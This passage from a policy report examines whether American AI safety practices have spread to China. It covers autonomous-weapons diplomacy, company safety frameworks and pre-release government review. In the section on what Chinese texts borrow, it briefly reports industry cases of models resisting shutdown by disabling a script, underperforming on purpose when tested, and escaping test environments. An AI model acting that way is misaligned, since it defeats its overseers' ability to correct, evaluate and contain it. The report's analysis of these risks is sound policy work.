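China endorsed the first text, which was mostly a list of concerns and an appeal for more discussion. It declined the second, which was more specific about human control and risk assessment. This fits the expectation that a rival will accept a principle more readily than a procedure. It also fits a simpler explanation, that China would rather promote its own text. When reporters asked about Seoul, China's foreign ministry said that China had explained its principles at the summit and pointed to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, but it gave no direct reason for declining.

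Russia has objected more openly. It has long held that autonomous weapons should be discussed under the UN's convention on conventional weapons, and it dislikes competing efforts led by Western governments. Every member of that convention can block a decision, so Russia risks less there than at a summit where the hosts write the text.

The biggest change in the table is that the United States endorsed the first two REAIM texts but declined the third. The third text called for governments to affirm human responsibility for AI weapons, test them thoroughly and train the people who use them, all of which the Pentagon's own directive already requires. Some attendees said that uncertainty about relations between Washington and Europe had made other governments hesitate too. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits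 but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not.

If governments sign a declaration because they are following the example of the country behind it, fewer should sign once that country no longer supports it. Support did fall, from about 60 governments to 35. But the Spanish text was also new and longer, and one summit is not enough evidence to separate the effects of these changes.

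### The UN conference on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. They decide by consensus, which in practice gives each a veto.

#### The September text

In September 2026 an expert group met in Geneva to finish a report that could serve as the basis for a treaty. *The Washington Post* later reported that American and Russian diplomats had pushed through large cuts on the last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) highlights the removal of a requirement that people review targets selected by AI. A Chinese summary, ifeng's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* ("US and Russia Reported to Have Weakened Safety Clauses in UN Talks on AI Weapons", 2026), says the cuts also deleted a requirement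 that weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and a call to consider ethics when using them.

This happened in a closed session with the UN's cameras off. The Americans and Russians each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

The summary in ifeng notes that several of the deleted clauses resembled the Pentagon's 2023 directive. The clause requiring a person to review each target is an exception, because the directive has never required that. American diplomats' removal of "reliable" from the international text is harder to explain, because it has been one of the Pentagon's published ethical principles for its own forces since 2020.

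Chinese readers also learned from the summary that Trump had ordered a revision of the directive and that the new version had not appeared.

#### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The convention's members met again from November 16 to 21 to decide whether to start treaty negotiations. Russia held up the opening day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish in one year.

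Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the week. Løvold plainly favors a treaty, but the account is detailed and names the changes one by one:

1. By Thursday evening, diplomats had put the key words in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
2. On Friday afternoon they discussed a "framework protocol", which would mainly specify and codify existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
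3. During the night, the majority gave up the promise of a protocol and accepted "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements.
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate".
5. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

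Delegates heard that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The expert group will now work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and members will then decide whether it should be binding.

The legal news site JURIST reports that the two governments gave different reasons. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. It also cited its 2024 paper calling for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defense interests. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. That is about half the members of the United Nations, well above the one-third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expected a norm to start spreading rapidly. But the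 United States and Russia, both critical states, can each block a treaty in this forum even if the norm spreads widely.

Switzerland's ambassador, Julien Thöni, who chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". It at least commits members to drafting a text. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that they had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

#### Where China stood

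In its UN papers, China has supported in principle a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, once conditions allow, but only for the narrow class it calls unacceptable. When the General Assembly passed its first resolution on these weapons in 2023, the United States voted in favor, Russia voted against and China abstained.

Løvold and JURIST blame Russia and the United States for the November outcome and do not describe what China did. This omission is weak evidence of Chinese support for a treaty, because once two governments had refused, a third that shared their doubts could stay quiet and keep its reputation with the 98.

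### When the publisher resists a binding rule

A government can believe in a rule and still oppose a treaty that contains it. American officials under earlier presidents also preferred non-binding commitments. NSCAI gave the usual reason in 2021, that Russia and China might sign a treaty and then cheat. A directive also lets the Pentagon grant waivers and rewrite the text when technology changes, which under a treaty would need other governments' consent. On this view, the American position in Geneva reflects a dislike of treaties and is weak evidence of how the Pentagon tests its weapons.

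That defense works better for the November conference than for the September cuts. The September text did not bind anyone, so cheating was not yet a danger. The United States may have removed words such as "reliable" because it feared they would later become law. A foreign diplomat could also conclude, with some reason, that the Pentagon no longer wanted to meet the standard. The directive was under revision, and Trump later rejected global AI regulation in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

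If the United States publishes a safety standard but refuses to be bound by it, the harm to the case for publishing depends on why a rival would copy. An army that tests its drones because it wants them to work doesn't need to believe the United States is sincere. A government that copies to look respectable gains less from a standard its publisher has disowned. The case suffers most when the rival's motive is fear, because a frightened rival relaxes only if it believes the United States will show restraint, and refusing to be bound makes that harder to believe.

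The episode also shows how easily agreement between rivals can mislead. The American and Russian positions were closer in November 2026 than in 2023, when the two countries voted on opposite sides of the General Assembly resolution. Russia, which already opposed new law, had hardly changed its position, while the United States had moved closer to Russia's position for its own reasons.

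## Company safety frameworks and civilian AI rules

Civilian AI provides the clearest evidence that Chinese organizations have used American safety work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) proposes rules for releasing powerful models that anyone can download, and cites OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Some of the team work for Z.AI, a leading Chinese AI company, and the others for Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise concerned with AI safety. No Chinese weapons official is known to have credited an American safety rule so openly. But companies, unlike armies, have customers and foreign regulators to satisfy, and citing OpenAI does not show that anyone in China tests models differently.

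### How a safety framework works

A company safety framework is a published set of rules for deciding when an AI model needs stronger safeguards. The company names the dangers that worry it most and sets a capability threshold for each, such as the ability to help a novice build a biological weapon. It then tests its models, and any that reach a threshold need those safeguards.

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, and OpenAI followed later that year, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). Anthropic hoped from the start that others would adopt the idea. Anthropic (2026) describes good risk governance as "proportional, iterative, and exportable".

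Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. Anthropic might conclude that a model has reached this threshold if, in tests, novices using it get much further through the difficult steps than novices with only a search engine. Once Anthropic concludes this, it must screen conversations for dangerous requests with programs called classifiers, control who is exempt from the screening, pay outsiders to look for ways around it, and guard the model against theft. The higher threshold is for models that could replace one of the few hundred experts able to help design a new kind of weapon.

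The promises behind the thresholds have become weaker. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's original commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

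Anthropic has also made some commitments that apply only if it is confident that other developers are doing the same. This is the assurance game again, with companies in place of governments. Anthropic still lists "example-setting" among the ways it hopes to spread its recommendations, alongside technical research and lobbying, but it no longer has enough confidence in its example to follow those recommendations regardless of what its competitors do.

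### From Seoul to Shanghai

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, was the only Chinese company among the first signers.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and tell users about the models' limits. These promises resemble parts of the Seoul text but omit its most demanding element, the thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes a newer version of the commitments, in which signers promise to assess the risk of misuse in "frontier fields", and suggests this may refer to catastrophic misuse.

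The first detailed Chinese framework of this type came from a research institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory, and a social enterprise, Concordia AI, rather than a company that sells AI. Published in July 2025, it sets "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable risk. A model that approaches a yellow line needs more protection and oversight, and crossing a red line can lead to limits on its development or release.

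Meanwhile, the Chinese government was writing its own guidance. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, released its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) gives the framework's stated purpose as carrying out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. A second version followed in September 2025 and a third in September 2026. These frameworks are not binding, and they cover far more than the extreme dangers that worry Anthropic.

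This order of events is consistent with American ideas reaching China through the Seoul summit. But TC260's second version came 16 months after the summit, which left time for many other influences, so the content of the texts is better evidence than their dates.

### What the Chinese texts borrow and add

According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, one of the Shanghai framework's red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and the framework recommends checking for this with WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. American researchers created both sets of questions and put them online, so a laboratory in Shanghai can run them on a model and compare the scores with those of American models. Writing such questions is much harder than using them, so publishing them makes it much easier for competitors to learn from them.

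Tse and colleagues borrowed a more elaborate test. OpenAI had trained an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) to be as useful as possible for biological and cyber misuse. It then compared this model with others to see how much danger its release would add. Tse and colleagues cite this work and say developers should treat such worst-case tests as a necessary step before releasing a model's weights. They also cite Anthropic's research on removing dangerous material from training data, and Meta's framework on how hard it is to monitor a model after release. These citations would pass a "smoking gun" test for the influence of published American research, but not of Anthropic's thresholds.

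Similar risk categories are weaker evidence of copying. The Shanghai framework treats large-scale persuasion and manipulation as a major danger. OpenAI's first framework also tracked persuasion, but the company dropped that category in April 2025, three months before the Shanghai framework appeared. The Chinese drafters may have worked from the older American text. They may also have had their own reasons, since the Chinese authorities worry about anything that could sway public opinion.

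| | Anthropic, 2026 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, 2025–2026 | TC260, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Thresholds for helping novices and for replacing rare experts | Red lines, checked with tests of the model | A warning about terrorists, and advice to keep weapons data out of training |
| Loss of human control | AI that could sabotage important work | Tests for uncontrolled AI research, among other dangers | People make the final decisions, with "circuit breakers" for emergencies |
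| Political content and lost jobs | Outside the policy | Not among the red lines | Both included |
| What decides the precautions | Tests and a written argument that the model is safe | Tests that place a model in a green, yellow or red zone | How capable a system is, what it does and how widely people use it |
| Origin of ideas | The American research group METR introduced the concept | American test questions | Unnamed "industry reports" of misbehaving models |

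TC260 made the largest additions. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, counted nearly 30 risks in the second version of its framework, including falling demand for labor and emotional dependence on chatbots. They think control of politically sensitive content, the main purpose of China's binding AI rules so far, will keep its priority. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also lists the use of export controls by "certain countries" to cut off the supply of chips and software as a safety risk, alongside stolen models and poisoned data. This includes American restrictions on selling chips to China.

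The passage in the third version that most suggests American influence is a box on unexpected behavior. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, performed worse on purpose when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports without naming a company. The shutdown case closely resembles experiments on OpenAI models, published in 2025 by the American group Palisade Research. Like Chinese writers on military AI, the drafters seem to have been at least as interested in American failures as in American rules.

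#### Why downloadable models need different safeguards

Many Chinese companies could not simply copy Anthropic's safeguards, because they let anyone download their best models. Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls, so it can screen requests, ban users and fix mistakes. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can do none of this for the downloaded copies. A user can switch off a separate screening program, and training the model further on a small number of harmful examples can stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

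Tse and colleagues therefore recommend lower thresholds for open-weight models. They ask developers to judge a model by what a skilled, well-funded attacker could turn it into, and to consider how well society could withstand the result. They also put more weight on safeguards applied before release. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data appears to be one of the most durable, because an attacker cannot restore a skill the model never learned. The attacker can still supply the missing information later, for example by giving the model access to documents.

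This is localization in Acharya's sense, since the framework keeps the American structure of thresholds, tests and safeguards but changes the parts that assume the developer controls the model. It also leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows that publishing weights makes that risk worse. That reading of the evidence is defensible, but it is also convenient for a company whose business depends on open weights.

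### Adoption in practice

Few Chinese developers have published frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have, and none is Chinese. Nine are American or American-owned, and the others are Naver of South Korea, Cohere of Canada and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The list still includes Anthropic's policy from May 2025, so it predates Z.AI's work with Concordia AI. But even the document from that work only makes recommendations to developers in general, whereas Anthropic's policy describes what Anthropic will do. Z.AI promised a framework in Seoul, and its first substantial contribution to one came 21 months after the Paris deadline.

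The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, compared Chinese and American companies in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. Outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, including their safety frameworks, risk assessments and plans for controlling very advanced AI. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. Among the Chinese companies, Z.AI and DeepSeek received a D and Alibaba Cloud a D−. The experts relied mostly on public documents and companies' answers to a survey, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little would score badly. The grades suggest that the gap between the best American companies and the rest is wider than the gap between the Chinese companies and the weaker American ones.

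Chinese researchers have tested models for dangerous capabilities and published the results. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory tested a range of models in seven risk areas and sorted them into its zones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that no model crossed a red line, or even a yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. In February 2026 Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the tests, covering five areas, in a later paper also titled *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*.

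Concordia AI runs a separate monitoring platform. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and in August that Concordia AI's risk indices had risen "severalfold". *AI Safety in China #24* describes tests by a major state-affiliated think tank, which found that most of the coding models it examined lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. This testing by outsiders shows that China has people who can test models, but not that a company would delay a product because of the results.

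The best evidence of a changed release is Z.AI's GLM-5.3. In August 2026 the company cited the model's potential for misuse and let vetted security partners examine it first. It then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, according to Tse and colleagues. Z.AI employees helped write this account, which omits test scores. Still, a company known for giving models away accepted a delay, which in the adoption model means a loss of competitive speed. Concordia AI has since reported that the Chinese model Kimi has new limits on help with cyberattacks and that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has set up a safety department.

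Staged release is also an American practice. OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse, and Tse and colleagues cite later work by Irene Solaiman, who helped run that release. OpenAI could therefore plausibly have influenced Z.AI, although any company worried about a model's hacking ability might think of showing it to security experts first.

American companies don't always pass the same test. Anthropic followed its policy in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold. But it later withdrew its pause commitment before any rival had forced it to choose whether to pause. It describes its new safety roadmaps as public goals rather than "hard commitments", so a Chinese company that had copied the 2023 policy word for word would now be promising more than Anthropic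 does.

### Other explanations for the resemblance

Z.AI's interest in thresholds may come more from the Seoul summit commitments, which it signed along with Anthropic and OpenAI, than from what Anthropic published on its website. This does not rule out American influence, because the commitments called for the kind of framework that American companies had already published.

Shared scientific networks probably mattered even more. The steering committee for *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a joint statement of research priorities, included Brian Tse of Concordia AI, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the head of the Frontier Model Forum. Concordia AI also contributed to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), along with researchers from Oxford, MIT and Stanford. Tse and colleagues thank Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the Singapore statement,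 for comments on their framework. They also discussed the subject at workshops in Paris and Shanghai.

Practices can also spread through professional contact, which DiMaggio and Powell would call normative pressure. This makes the effect of publication hard to isolate. Tse and colleagues could have heard about OpenAI's worst-case test from another researcher and looked up the reference afterward. Weapons engineers lack such contact with their rivals, so the same publications might have much less effect on military AI.

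Foreign law gives Chinese companies another motive to adopt American safety practices. GovAI notes that company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the European Union's AI Act. According to Tse and colleagues, the EU's code of practice requires providers of the riskiest open models to evaluate them, test them against attack and report serious incidents. A Chinese company that wants European customers may therefore adopt an American practice because European regulators expect it. Simmons and colleagues would class this as pressure from a regulator, even though American companies supplied the idea.

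Domestic regulation best explains the TC260 frameworks. Sheehan and Singer think the second version was written mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and companies. TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, although a United Nations meeting the following week would have reached more foreigners. The first two versions both came with official English translations, so foreign opinion mattered somewhat. But TC260 also did follow-up work that a document written purely for show would not need. Within four months of releasing the first version, it had used it to plan technical standards, and ten days after releasing the second, it invited organizations to help draft a standard for grading risks.

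Bureaucratic rivalry may also be a factor. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the yearly updates help China's internet regulator, which oversees TC260, keep its influence over AI policy. The regulator would have this motive even if no American company had ever published a framework.

Chinese officials are unlikely to publicize American influence. In September 2026, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (AsiaOne) reported that warnings from Anthropic researchers about AI escaping control had drawn attention in China. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry that month dismissed as "fearmongering" a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive for a coordinated slowdown. Yet TC260's third version, released the same month, makes preventing loss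 of control one of its five principles. The Anthropic warnings came too late to have prompted that principle, which was already in the 2025 version. The Chinese government evidently can share American concerns about AI and still reject an American proposal for addressing them.

### Influence in the other direction

There is no good evidence that American companies have adopted a Chinese safety practice. Until recently they would have had less to copy, and METR's list shows that most large American developers had frameworks before Z.AI helped write one. Americans do notice Chinese ideas, though. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) mentions that two Chinese experts spoke by video at a Capitol Hill panel that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted in April 2026.

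Wong and Fedasiuk worry more about other countries. They describe China's joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia and its efforts to translate technical standards for Southeast Asian governments. A government that buys Chinese data centers and takes advice from Chinese consultants may find it convenient to adopt Chinese rules too. This is mostly direct technical help and trade, so it is weak evidence about the effects of publication, but it shows that China, like the United States, hopes to spread its rules.

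Chinese rules can also affect American developers without anyone copying them. Chinese regulators restrict what companies may use to train their models, and Wong and Fedasiuk note that the models still reflect those restrictions after a user downloads them and removes the basic filters. An American company that builds a product on a Chinese open-weight model inherits some of their effects, even if its engineers don't know the restrictions exist.

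Chinese companies that already filter their training data for forbidden political content could use the same staff and software to remove weapons information, which would make this American safeguard easier for them to adopt. The second TC260 framework recommends excluding such information. If Chinese companies do so, it will be hard to tell whether they were persuaded by American research or extended a practice they had developed for censorship.

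### Government review before release

Since 2023, China has required companies to enter their AI models in a public registry of algorithms before offering them to the Chinese public. The models must also reflect "core socialist values". Under a technical standard called TC260-003, the developer samples 4,000 items from each source of training data and may not use the source if more than 5 percent of them contain "illegal and negative" information. The developer must also score the model's answers and suspend users who keep trying to get forbidden answers.

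The United States moved toward review before release in June 2026, when an executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before they are released. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable until July 1. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

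| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2023 | June 2026 |
| Models covered | Any generative AI service for the Chinese public | The most advanced models |
| Before release | The developer checks its data and the model's answers, then registers | The government gets access up to 30 days early |
| Main concern | Political content | Probably national security, though the tests are not public |
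| Legal force | Mandatory | Voluntary on paper, with pressure in practice |

China's registration system predates the American order by three years, so it cannot be a copy of it, and nothing public suggests that the United States copied China. American officials already had a precedent at home, because OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let a government institute test their models before release. Anthropic's announcement that its Mythos model could exploit unknown software flaws on an unprecedented scale gave them a more recent reason to act. Wong and Fedasiuk suggested in May 2026 that Washington's preference for light regulation might be changing after that announcement.

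The Chinese and American systems therefore share little beyond the idea that a government may want to know about a model before its public release. China's political checks cover what a model says about politics, while American weapons tests cover whether it can help someone make a weapon, so a model could pass either one and fail the other.

China could now borrow from the United States by adding tests for weapons or hacking ability to its registration process. TC260's interest in both dangers makes this possible, and matching test questions or score limits would be good evidence of copying. But Chinese regulators have little to copy because, as of early November, the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).
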